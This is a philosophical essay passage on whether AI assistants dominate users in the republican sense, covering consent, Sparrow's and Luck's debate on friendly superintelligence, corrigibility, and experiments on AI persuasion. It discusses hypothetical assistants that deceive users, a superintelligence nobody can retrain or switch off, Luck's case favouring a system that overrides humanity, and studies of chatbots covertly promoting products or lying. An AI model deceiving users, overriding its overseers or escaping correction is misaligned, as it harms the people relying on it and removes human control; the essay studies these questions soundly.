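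Even then, the yes may be Ana's own doing. Cova's *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual* describes a standard version of Harry Frankfurt's 1969 example, in which Connie votes Republican for her own reasons. She would never vote Democrat without first thinking deeply about a certain policy. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain and will make her vote Republican if she starts to think deeply about it. She never does, so the neuroscientist never acts. Many philosophers judge that Connie is responsible for her vote although she couldn't have voted otherwise. But she was socially unfree, because another person had closed off the alternative, and Ana may likewise be responsible for a yes that she was not free to withhold. Levy's *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* objects to ignoring interveners who never act. In one of its cases, Jillian sees a child drowning. Her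 phobia of deep water would stop her from reaching the child, but unknown to her a surgeon is ready to suppress it if she decides to try. She doesn't try, and she seems responsible for the child's death because she would have succeeded with the surgeon's help. Levy sees no principled reason to assume that an unused intervener can give someone an ability but can't take one away, so we can't assume that Connie keeps the abilities that responsibility requires. Cova replies that we can judge Connie responsible directly, without first comparing her with a voter who has no chip. If Levy is right, we can be less sure that Connie is responsible, but that gives us no reason to doubt that she is unfree.

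Another view is that Ana's consent is valid but given within a relation of domination. The best support comes from work on sexual consent, where philosophers have thought hardest about unequal power. In *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, Rees and Ichikawa (2024) describe Taylor, a 20-year-old student who becomes infatuated with her professor, Gregory, who is in his mid-40s. He notices and encourages her, adding personal messages and then innuendo to his academic feedback. One day he "accidentally" admits that he is attracted to her, and she kisses him. They have a secret affair for a couple of months.

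Rees and Ichikawa argue that Taylor consents and that Gregory seriously wrongs her anyway. There are two problems with the explanation many people would give, that nobody can consent across such a difference in power. Sex without consent is rape, yet even supporters of a ban on these relationships rarely want to prosecute professors like Gregory for it. The explanation is also unfair to Taylor, who could recognise that Gregory wronged her only if she stopped thinking of herself as a competent adult who made her own decision. Rees and Ichikawa call this "agential demotion". A university can forbid the relationship because of what the professor does with his position, without telling the student that she didn't really consent.

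Unlike Gregory, who used his position to draw Taylor in, the restrained assistant never used its power over Ana. Taylor's case therefore shows that a complaint about the relationship may remain even after genuine consent, but not that the assistant wronged Ana. Pettit points out that such a complaint doesn't need a culprit, since people can address it to whoever is able to put things right, such as a state with inadequate laws. So Ana could stand by her consent, let the assistant manage her savings, and still demand that its developer or the legislature put a check on what it can tell her.

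This seems to describe her situation well, but it implies that her consent is exactly as valid as it would be if the assistant couldn't deceive her. On some accounts of consent, it would instead be defective because it depended on the assistant's restraint.

*Caring for Valid Sexual Consent* (Israel 2024) comes closest to this position. Israel starts from people who feel violated after sex that they agreed to, even though nobody did anything against their will. The usual conditions for valid consent concern only the person who gives it, and Israel adds one about the person who receives it. You validly consent to something only if you trust, with good reason, that the other person will do that and nothing further without your consent. Israel compares this to the classical account of knowledge, on which a true belief isn't knowledge if the person had no good reason to hold it. Likewise, if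 someone had no good reason to expect the other person to stay within the limits of their consent, the consent isn't valid even if the other person does.

Israel takes a similar idea from Quill Kukla, who holds that an activity is consensual only if everyone involved understands that the others can and would stop once someone was no longer taking part as a free agent. Both accounts make consent depend partly on what the other party *would* do, which helps explain what is wrong with the watchful assistant. However, Israel is concerned with whether people keep to an agreement, not how they obtained it.

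Israel's view is that depending on someone's restraint spoils consent only when the dependence is unjustified. If we extend this condition to the way the assistant asks, Ana's yes is defective when she has no idea whether the assistant is honest, even if it is scrupulously honest. Her yes may become valid if she learns that auditors have read ten million of its conversations and found no lies, even though the assistant is just as able to lie as before. That would satisfy Israel, who requires good reason for trust, but not Pettit, who requires control. Israel doesn't require good motives either. We can validly hand our car keys to a valet who returns the car only because he is afraid of the police.

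The broader view would condemn far too much, because nearly everyone who asks for something could have lied about it, including a neighbour who wants to borrow a ladder. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, gives a similar warning about people whom a third party coerces into consenting. If we define coercion by what people are already entitled to, we may have to count someone as coerced whenever conditions short of perfect justice partly caused their consent. Enoch adds that we can't rescue all these transactions just by pointing out that the person who receives the consent is blameless.

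Defenders of the broader view could make it less drastic by treating the validity of consent as a matter of degree. Dougherty argues that some consent makes a wrongful act less grave without making it permissible. Ana's yes might then give the assistant partial permission. But this still implies that the assistant does something at least slightly wrong when it manages her savings, and it is hard to say what it should have done instead.

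A better way to keep what is plausible in this view is to treat it as a point about evidence. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the assistant gives a customer the misdescription that favours yes, and that otherwise it gives the plain terms. Her bank sees only that she agreed. Customers say yes with probability 0.95 after the misdescription and 0.60 after the plain terms, so the share of all yeses that come from deceived customers is

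(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.095 / 0.635, or about 15 percent.

The bank therefore has good reason to ask for more than a yes before it moves anyone's money. But Ana heard the plain terms, so she is among the 85 percent of customers who weren't deceived. Her permission is still valid, although the deception of the others makes that harder for anyone else to know.

The table compares the views on the three assistants.

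| Why Ana's yes is or isn't valid | Incapable assistant | Restrained assistant | Watchful assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid if nothing actually interfered | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Valid if nothing interfered and she could have refused | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| Valid only if she had good reason to trust the assistant | Depends on her reasons | Depends on her reasons | Invalid if she has no good reason to trust it |
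| Defective if it depended on the assistant's restraint | Valid | Defective | Defective |

One could also hold that Ana's yes is valid but given within a dominated relation. This view has no row of its own because it combines one of the first two rows with the republican verdict that both the restrained and the watchful assistant dominate her. The second row seems the better choice. Her yes then gives permission to the restrained assistant, even though she is unfree, but not to the watchful one.

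### The circularity problem

Even if Ana's yes can be valid, a further yes to the assistant's power itself may not make that power acceptable. The slavery contract shows that such consent wouldn't be enough if she then lost control. She might instead consent as the woman with the cabinet does, by setting terms and keeping the right to change them, but the assistant can also affect how she uses that right.

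The following argument is a reconstruction from the republican idea of control, not a published theorem.

1. A power to interfere with someone is harmless, in the sense that it doesn't dominate her, only if she controls it, either herself or through others acting for her.
2. She exercises her own control by making decisions, such as whether to accept the power, what terms to set, and when to object or withdraw.
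3. The assistant's power is a power to redirect her decisions, including these ones.
4. So whatever she decides about the power, the assistant could have led her to decide something else.
5. A decision that the assistant could have redirected at will can't be what keeps the assistant in check. Her consent alone therefore can't supply the control.

The last step needs the most support, and a change to the cabinet example provides some. Suppose the woman's partner lies so well that he could make up a story to stop her whenever she was about to ask for the key. He has never done this. The 24-hour rule is still in force, and he would obey it if she asked. But whether she ever asks is now up to him, so the rule no longer gives her control over the key.

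One might object that the restrained assistant didn't redirect any of Ana's decisions, so they were her own and could control it. A defender of negative liberty can make this objection, and can also reject the argument's first step. Republicans can't object this way, because they would be treating the assistant's restraint as the thing that gives Ana control, and they deny that a master's restraint gives his slave any. The argument therefore shows that someone who accepts the republican account of domination can't use consent alone to escape its verdict on Ana, not that consent is worthless.

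Asking Ana to confirm her answer doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose she has to say yes twice, and the assistant describes the choice to her each time. If her two answers are independent, she says yes both times with probability 0.95², or 0.9025, when she hears the encouraging misdescription, and 0.10², or 0.01, when she hears the discouraging one. The assistant's range grows slightly, from 0.85 to 0.8925. If Ana repeats her first answer, the range stays at 0.85. Now suppose she answers only once, but an independent checker catches nine misdescriptions in ten before she hears them and gives her the plain terms.

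| Safeguard | Highest probability of agreement the assistant can produce | Lowest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana says yes once | 0.950 | 0.100 | 0.850 |
| Ana has to say yes twice | 0.9025 | 0.010 | 0.8925 |
| Ana says yes once, with an independent checker | 0.635 | 0.550 | 0.085 |

The second confirmation gives the assistant another decision to redirect, whereas the checker makes it less able to redirect the decision Ana was already making. Confirmation screens may still help against slips and haste, which is usually why designers add them.

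### Doctors and lawyers

This argument may seem to prove too much, because doctors have a great deal of power over what their patients decide, even without lying. Schmidt gives the example of a surgeon who can say either that ninety out of a hundred patients are alive five years after an operation or that ten out of a hundred are dead. The two descriptions are equivalent, but more patients may choose the operation if they hear the first. A surgeon who was willing to lie about the alternatives could influence the choice much more. If a patient's consent can't control this power, it might seem to follow that surgeons dominate all their patients and that nobody validly consents to surgery.

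Neither conclusion follows. The circularity argument is about control and leaves open whether consent is valid, so a patient who was told the truth can still authorise the operation. The only source of control it rules out is consent by itself. Another doctor can examine the same scan, the hospital keeps records, and a court can award damages. These checks work even if the surgeon has completely misled the patient, because they don't depend on what the surgeon told her.

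We can see how much records and outside review matter by considering a case without them. If a remote island's only doctor keeps no notes and nobody else is competent to question the doctor's decisions, the islanders are at the doctor's mercy, even if they sign a form before every operation and are grateful afterwards. More signatures wouldn't change this. Many people would accept the argument's conclusion here without any philosophy.

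A lawyer is a slightly different case, because clients often hire lawyers to make decisions for them. Pettit, whom Schmidt quotes, uses hired agents as an example of interference that people invite on terms they set. A client can tell her lawyer what to aim for, and can dismiss him if he does something else. But if she asks him whether he has handled her case badly, she is relying on the person she would be complaining about, and he could tell her that the case was hopeless from the start. To keep control, she needs to be able to consult a lawyer who has no stake in the answer, and to take her complaint to a body that will hear it whatever her own lawyer says.

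The argument is harder to accept for informal advice. Pettit's account already implied that Ana's oldest friend dominates her in this one choice, and by the circularity argument, Ana can't change this by saying "I trust you". Anyone who found the first conclusion excessive will find the second excessive too. But the excess comes from the first step, Pettit's condition for a power to be harmless, not from anything special about consent.

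### Controls that the assistant cannot reach

The third step of the argument is a factual claim, and it is rarely true of all of a person's decisions. The assistant may be able to mislead Ana about savings accounts but not about whether her sister is trustworthy. Any decision the assistant can't redirect could give her some control over it.

One such decision is one she made earlier. Before she first talks to the assistant, Ana could instruct her bank not to move more than £500 until her sister has confirmed the transfer. The assistant would have had no influence over that instruction. But if she could cancel it immediately, the assistant could get her to do so. She should therefore tell the bank to cancel the rule only on 24 hours' notice and after speaking to her sister. The woman with the locked cabinet used a delay to protect herself from her own cravings, and Ana would use one to protect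 herself from decisions that the assistant may have put into her head.

Ana can also rely on other people. Schmidt notes that control may be indirect, as when citizens control traffic regulations without supervising every decision about them because somebody does so on their behalf. An inspector who compares the assistant's descriptions with the actual accounts could do this for Ana, even if she never learns that the inspector exists.

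Such people also have to be beyond the assistant's influence. If Ana chooses her checker from a list that the assistant recommends, it could steer her to someone careless, and the check would again depend on the assistant. A public inspector avoids this because Ana doesn't choose the inspector. But then she can't set the inspector's terms on her own, as the woman did with her partner.

Pettit faces the same difficulty with the state, and lists three ways it differs from the friend who holds the passport. Nobody alive set up the state. It has power over many people at once, so one citizen can't impose terms on it without affecting the others. And citizens will never agree unanimously on the terms. He therefore gives up individual consent as the test of whether a state dominates its citizens. Instead, he asks whether they share equally in controlling it, through constraints that everyone who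 accepts living on equal terms with others could support. By this test, Ana's protection would come from terms that she and the other customers impose together, and it would hold even on days when the assistant could have talked any one of them out of those terms.

Shared control is harder to redirect than one person's consent, but the assistant may still be able to redirect it. If the inspectors rely on the assistant's own summaries to learn about savings accounts, it could mislead them just as it could mislead Ana, and their approval would give her no more control than her tick did.

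## Whether a well-disposed AI system would still dominate

The restrained assistant has always told Ana the truth, but republicans say it dominates her unless somebody else controls what it can tell her. They treat its honesty like a master's kindness. A master may turn cruel, however, whereas engineers might one day build an AI system that is far more reliably good than any person. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that people would be unfree even under such a system.

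### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow was responding to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who said in 1970 that computers might keep people as pets "if we're lucky". Many people who worry about *superintelligence*, AI far smarter than any human, hope at least to make it *friendly*, or generally well disposed towards people. Some even like the idea of being pets. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that people would want to be the family pet. Sparrow objects that people kept as pets would still have an owner, even if the owner were kind.

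Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in numbered premises. Slightly rearranged, they are:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere in their choices at will, without their having any control over it, dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in their choices at will, and they would have no control over it.
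5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The first three premises rely on Pettit's account of freedom. Sparrow supports the fourth by pointing out that citizens can keep a government in check because they can overthrow it as a last resort. Most writers on superintelligence expect that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. People would then have only its friendliness to protect them, just as a kindly master's slaves have only his kindness.

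Sparrow considers two ways of avoiding this conclusion. The first is to have the system ask people what they want and then help them achieve it. Sparrow replies that a government must listen to its citizens and also be unable to go ahead if it fails to convince them, whereas a superintelligence could stop listening whenever it liked. The circularity problem makes this worse, because a system that could change people's answers at will could consult everyone and still get the answer it preferred.

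The second way is to build a system that never wants to harm anyone. Sparrow thinks this wouldn't be enough either, because the system could still harm people if it wanted to. People would keep their freedom only if the system *could not* act against their interests, presumably because it was designed so that it could never want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something with such limited desires would be an agent at all. He also warns that fixed motives would be dangerous if the system's idea of people's interests differed from theirs.

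Luck answers the point about agency. You probably can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, but you are still an agent. A friendly superintelligence might have to be incapable of many more desires, but it isn't clear why that would stop it being an agent.

Sparrow's second reply also makes the fourth premise depend on what engineers can achieve, because if an inability to want harm would preserve people's freedom, a deep enough kind of friendliness would too. Pettit made a similar allowance in 2008 for restraints that disable a person, as a phobia does. But even a system that is unable to want harm could harm people *if it wanted to*. If that is enough for domination, no design of the system's motives could prevent it; otherwise, Sparrow needs another reason for saying that a reliably friendly system dominates. Simpson's crowds suggest that it isn't enough, since any large group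 of neighbours could overpower Ana if they all wanted to.

Sparrow also expects people to pander to the system in case it turns against them. That would make sense with a master who might change, but people who knew that nothing could alter the system's friendliness would have no good reason to fear it or defer to it, so they might even pass the eyeball test.

In another respect, Sparrow's standard is too weak. A system that couldn't act against people's interests might still overrule them for their own good. Under Pettit's later definition, that system would dominate them because they wouldn't control it. But Sparrow uses the 1997 definition, under which domination depends on whether a power has to track people's interests.

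### Luck's comparison with God

Luck replies to Sparrow by putting God in the place of the superintelligence. God could interfere in anyone's choices at will, and nobody could control or overthrow God. So if Sparrow's argument works, people should want God not to exist. Anyone who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe in God, has to find a relevant difference between God and a friendly superintelligence or reject one of Sparrow's premises.

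Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a God is therefore perfectly good, because God always knows which action is best and nothing irrational can prevent God from doing it. God need never have intervened in the world, but must be able to.

Luck finds that all of Sparrow's reasons also apply to God. God's goodness doesn't prevent domination, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. If God consulted people first, they still couldn't remove God from power. God can't want anything immoral, but few people conclude that God isn't an agent. People also can't look God in the eye as equals.

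Luck suggests that people who want God to exist should qualify Sparrow's first premise, and supports this with two imagined futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps people develop technologies that make them decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has superintelligent AI or is close to having it. In the first future, the system can't act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the system can act against human interests, and it stops them. The second system dominates humanity, but Luck thinks it is the better one to have. Luck concludes that people should want *optimal* freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while something can still stop them when stopping them is right.

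Parenting is a more familiar example. The philosopher Anca Gheaus has argued that removing all of parents' power to interfere arbitrarily in their children's choices would harm the children too much, because they need intimacy and adequate care. She concludes that people raising children should minimize domination rather than eliminate it.

The comparison with God is weakest in how each comes to be good. Swinburne's God is good by nature and cannot want to do wrong. A friendly superintelligence would be good because its makers had succeeded, and they might have failed without noticing. Someone could reasonably welcome a being that cannot want to do wrong but not one that merely happens not to want to. People also have no say in whether God exists, but they can decide whether to build a superintelligence.

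The two futures show that something should be able to stop an atrocity, but not that its power to do so must be uncontrolled. A court that humans and aliens ran together could also have stopped the attack, on terms that both had helped to set. Luck's story has no such court, so the system is the best protection available. Sparrow could agree that people in that position should accept less freedom. He and Luck would then agree that the system takes away freedom, and disagree only about how often the loss is worth accepting.

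Luck's argument also assumes that the system interferes only when it is right to. Suppose that one in every thousand of humanity's major decisions would lead to an atrocity. The system recognises 99 percent of these decisions but also mistakes 1 percent of the acceptable ones for atrocities. In a thousand decisions it would rightly stop about one and wrongly stop about ten, so roughly nine in ten of its interventions would be mistakes. Preventing an atrocity might be worth ten mistakes, but people would badly need a way to appeal, and nothing would force the system to give them one.

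Parents are a doubtful model for the same reason. Children outgrow their parents' power, and a court can remove them from abusive parents. Luck accepts that adults differ from children in important ways, and isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would interfere only for the right reasons. Luck claims only that if building one would be bad, it wouldn't be because people lost freedom to the right kind of agent.

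### Trained values: good will or an outside check?

Developers choose what to train into an AI system and can test the result before anyone relies on it, whereas nobody chooses a master's character for him. Trained honesty might therefore seem to be an external check on the system, unlike a master's kindness.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, separate the question of which constraints an AI system should follow from the techniques for making it follow them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers train the system on many individual human judgements, while in *constitutional AI* they train it to follow a written list of principles. Either technique leaves open who chooses the constraints, which could be a few experts or everyone the system affects.

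Values don't become an external check just because they came from outside. The kindly master's parents may have spent years teaching him to be gentle, but his slaves are still not free, because the gentleness is now part of his character and he decides how to act on it. An assistant's honesty similarly affects Ana only through the assistant's own choice of what to tell her.

Training could, however, go deeper than any upbringing. If it left the assistant unable to lie, rather than just unwilling, Ana would be dealing with the incapable assistant, which has no power that needs checking. But auditors can't easily tell an inability to lie from a very firm unwillingness, because neither kind of assistant would lie in the conversations they read. If they read a million conversations and find no lies, they can be about 95 percent confident that the assistant lies in fewer than three conversations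 per million of the same kind. This should reassure a defender of negative liberty, but it doesn't show that the assistant is unable to lie.

Developers can also keep changing an assistant's values after people have come to depend on it, whereas the master's parents can't remake his character when he is forty. A developer can retrain the assistant and release the new version within two weeks, so Ana may depend on the developer's good will as well as the assistant's.

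| Who can change the assistant's values | What Ana's protection depends on |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Whether those values leave the assistant able to mislead her |
| Only the assistant | The assistant's good will |
| The developer, whenever it likes | The good will of both the assistant and the developer |
| The developer, with the consent of a body that acts for customers | The assistant's good will, unless that body can also catch and reverse a lie |

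The last arrangement controls the developer's power to retrain the assistant, but not the assistant's current power to lie. Someone who worries only about who can alter the assistant's values will miss the second power.

Whether an assistant's values act as an external check also depends on whose power they are supposed to check. Suppose a bank uses the assistant to talk to its customers, and instructs it to tell Ana falsely that a rival account has closed. The developer has trained the assistant to refuse such instructions, and the bank can't retrain it. The assistant's honesty is therefore an external check on the bank, much as a lock would be, because the assistant won't lie to Ana however much the bank wants it to. But the developer can change that honesty at will, and in the assistant itself the honesty is only good will, because it is part of the assistant's own character.

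Developers also train systems to accept human oversight. A system that accepts correction and shutdown is called *corrigible*. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) observes that a corrigible superintelligence would be accepting constraints that it could overcome. If people can correct a system only while it is willing to let them, they depend on its good will, just as the woman with the locked cabinet would depend on her partner's if only decency made her partner return the key.

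Steingrüber and Baum add that reasonable people disagree deeply about what AI systems should do, so developers can't justify a system's values simply by showing that those values are correct. Giving the people the system affects a say in its values might provide a political justification instead. But people can have a say without having control. *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas 2024) complains that developers usually decide whether to act on what the public tells them, and that citizens can't force them to. If customers vote on the assistant's values once, and the developer may rewrite those values a month later, the vote gives Ana little more control than the slavery contract gave the foreigner in Rome.

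### The system, its developer or the firm that deploys it

Pettit requires a dominator to be an agent that can decide whether to interfere, and it isn't obvious that an AI system is one. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automated systems can't dominate anyone because they have no will or intentions. They think governments could make people freer by letting software apply the law. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has a lot of discretion, even if all citizens had an equal say in adopting that standard and can appeal against the officer's decisions. Software has no moods, so nobody would gain anything by deferring to it.

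They accept that software can carry out its owner's will. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, and customers can't contest the results, the algorithm just applies the bankers' priorities. To remedy this, they propose that the people's representatives introduce such systems, that citizens be able to contest the decisions, and that designers use only factors everyone can accept.

The claim that software has no will is more plausible for a red-light camera than for Ana's assistant, which has to choose what to tell her and can work towards a goal over many steps. The assistant may have no feelings, but republicans already count companies as dominators without supposing that companies have feelings.

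*Up Close and Personal*, a paper about workplace domination, explains two conditions that Pettit places on dominators. A dominator must be able to choose voluntarily whether to interfere. If a kidnapper forces someone at gunpoint to guard a prisoner, the guard doesn't dominate the prisoner, because both are subject to the kidnapper's will. A dominator must also know something about whom its actions affect, and how. This second condition can't be very demanding, because Pettit thinks the distant owners of a large corporation dominate workers they know only as numbers on a page.

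Ana's assistant meets the knowledge condition if it can tell which misdescription would change her answer. It is harder to say whether the assistant chooses voluntarily. Even if its training and instructions settle everything it says, its position differs from that of the guard at gunpoint, because the gun forces the guard to act against his will, whereas training forms whatever will the assistant has.

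Michael Thompson, a critic of Pettit, had argued that employers don't really choose how to treat their workers, because the market dictates it. *Up Close and Personal* replies that even if competition settled every economic decision, employers could still decide whether to harass their staff or interfere in their politics. Similarly, developers might fix an assistant's main goal and still leave it many choices about how to pursue it.

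A developer could not easily claim that competition forced it to release a persuasive assistant before anyone could check it. *Up Close and Personal* adopts an account on which people act involuntarily only if they have no acceptable alternative. Workers who must take a job or starve have no acceptable alternative, but an employer who would only lose some profit has one. A developer that could have waited likewise acted voluntarily.

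On the paper's account, a worker can also have two dominators. The owners decide what the firm produces and where, while a manager decides how fast people work and what they wear. Ana could likewise be subject to a developer, a bank and an assistant at the same time, each with a different power over her.

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, puts most of the responsibility on developers and the organisations that deploy their systems. The dissertation is about AI in areas such as health care, finance, the courts and public administration, where decisions affect the *basic liberties* that people need in order to live as equals. One system for predicting patients' needs consistently gave Black patients scores that were too low, and as a result they didn't receive the care they needed. Maas says that calling such a system an agent is shorthand, because its effects depend on the people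 who build and use it. (A footnote does suggest that an algorithm can count as an agent because it changes state depending on whom it interacts with, but so does a vending machine.)

This raises the problem of the mugger in the park again. If a system that decides on childcare benefits dominates the parents who apply, does it also dominate someone who may have children one day? Maas answers that everyone in a digital society is already dominated in a general way, because innovators can release new technology before there are rules for it. The domination becomes personal once someone is subject to a particular unregulated system. Maas names "AI Labs" as the dominators.

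Maas's answer explains why people outside marginalised groups may also have a complaint. For example, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT disrupted the work of teachers and scriptwriters. But the answer also seems to count innovators who haven't yet built anything as dominators, and on Lovett and Pettit's account, a power that someone may acquire later isn't yet domination. *Up Close and Personal* deals with a similar difficulty more neatly. Alex Gourevitch had argued that everyone who upheld Roman slavery was a master of every slave. The paper replies that these people helped give the masters their power without being masters. Weak regulation could likewise allow AI labs to dominate people without making every future innovator a dominator.

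Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, attributes the power both to algorithms and to the companies and executives behind them. In one example, a man secretly shops online for an engagement ring. He uses a private browser window so that adverts for rings won't appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master to avoid punishment. The man has changed his behaviour because of the algorithm, but it is less clear that anyone dominates him, since the algorithm doesn't decide whether to spoil the surprise and nobody at the advertising company knows about it.

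Hamilton's political examples are more convincing. Before an important election in Turkey, Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, complied with demands from the country's leaders to censor some content. A foreign executive had a say in what Turkish voters could read, and they had no way to hold him to account. Leaving the network wouldn't have solved this, because X would still have influenced how other people voted, and therefore the government everyone had to live under.

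To find out who has power over Ana, we can use the test that Kolodny suggested on the republicans' behalf. For each party, we ask whether she would hear a lie if that party wanted her to and what everyone else wanted stayed the same. The table assumes that nobody else would catch the lie.

| Arrangement | Assistant | Developer | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads out the bank's text, and only the bank can change the software | No | No | Yes |
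| The assistant chooses its own words and refuses orders to lie, but the developer can retrain it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, except that the assistant obeys the bank's orders to lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant is a superintelligence that nobody can instruct, retrain or switch off | Yes | No | No |

Sparrow's argument is about the last arrangement, in which the developer has given up its power over Ana by building a system it can't control. If an AI system can't be a dominator, then nobody dominates her. That would be strange, because she would be at least as much at the system's mercy as she had been at the developer's. A republican therefore has good reason to count such a system as a dominator, even if calling today's systems agents is often just shorthand.

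Making AI systems perfectly obedient would avoid the last arrangement, but would give more power to whoever gives the orders. In a 2026 talk, *Slaves to the algorithms?*, Sparrow warned that AI could free governments from any fear of revolution. A government that relies on human soldiers and officials has to consider that they may refuse to act against their fellow citizens, but obedient machines would not refuse. Developers could train the machines to refuse some orders, which would be an external check on the government as long as it couldn't retrain them, but the citizens would then depend on whoever could retrain them.

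## How much power AI systems have to redirect choices

The republican verdict on Ana depends on what her assistant can do. The example stipulates that the assistant's misdescriptions could make the probability that she says yes as high as 0.95 or as low as 0.10. Researchers have measured how far real AI systems can move people's opinions, purchases, donations and signatures. They have found some large effects, but mostly in one direction at a time and on decisions less important than what to do with one's savings.

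### Opinions

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an early trial in which 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4, a model from OpenAI. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, the odds that they agreed with it more after the debate were 81.7 percent higher than in debates between people. An increase of that size would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. The estimate was rough, with a confidence interval from 26 to 161 percent. Without the personal information, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over people.

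Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran much larger experiments with the UK government's AI Security Institute. They had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the most persuasive ordinary model, a version of GPT-4o, moved people by almost 12 points. In one experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

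Personal information added less than half a point on average in these experiments, so it may matter less than the early trial suggested. Facts helped more. Models told to provide facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models told only to persuade. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned more for doing well against the AI. Models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, measured against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. In a later test against coached debaters, the AI's advantage disappeared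 when the researchers made it write messages as short and as slowly as the debaters did. The models therefore seem to persuade people partly by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down.

These effects fade. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But fading protects people less when they have consented to something than when they have only formed an opinion. If Ana says yes at the end of a conversation, the assistant can start moving her money that afternoon, even if she would have gone back to her old opinion by spring.

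### Signatures, donations and books

A change in someone's opinion may be a poor guide to what they will agree to do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) told models to persuade people to sign real petitions. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Signing was therefore a small act of consent as well as a political act. Across two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, a persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral one.

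The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Providing facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the petition. Getting supporters to act is easier than persuading opponents, so the 19.7-point effect probably overstates the AI's power to redirect people against their leanings.

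In the experiments with canvassers, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came closest to measuring a power to redirect. They asked 2,012 American readers to pick an e-book, which the readers expected to receive. The researchers had randomly chosen one book in five to be sponsored, but didn't tell most of the readers. Afterwards, the readers said which books they thought the system had promoted. The last column gives the average accuracy of their guesses, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

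| How participants looked for a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

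Instructing the chatbot to promote sponsored books raised the share of people who chose one by 34.4 percentage points compared with the neutral chatbot. The encouraging misdescription would raise Ana's probability of saying yes by almost the same amount, 35 points. Warnings and labels did not change people's choices by a statistically significant amount.

The chatbots rarely invented facts outright. They praised and embellished the sponsored books, and described the others flatly or with reservations. The flat descriptions and reservations best predicted what people chose. Much of this influence therefore lies between honest argument and misrepresentation, where it is hard to say whether it counts as interference in Pettit's sense.

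### Pushing the same decision both ways

Ana's range has a lower limit as well as an upper one, and few experiments have tested both. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with AI models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The models were allowed to lie and argued either for or against the theory. They could substantially raise or lower average belief, and people who heard the case for the theory reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it. When the researchers told the models to give only accurate information, the models became much worse at promoting conspiracies. Much of their power to promote conspiracies therefore seems to have depended on misrepresentation.

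According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, conversations of about six minutes with a chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and Harris supporters more than two points towards Donald Trump. These shifts are modest but larger than the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice, which *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts below one percentage point. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

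The book experiment randomized which books the chatbot promoted, so we can use it to roughly estimate a range. Suppose each participant chose from a single set of five books, one of them sponsored. An average book then had a 61.2 percent chance of being chosen when the chatbot promoted it, and a (100 − 61.2)/4, or 9.7 percent, chance when the chatbot promoted another book. The range is therefore 0.612 − 0.097, or about 0.51. It would be smaller for participants who saw more books. Ana's range of 0.85 is much wider, but it depends on outright lies that the chatbots rarely told. On the other hand, most people probably care more about where they keep their savings than about which novel they read next.

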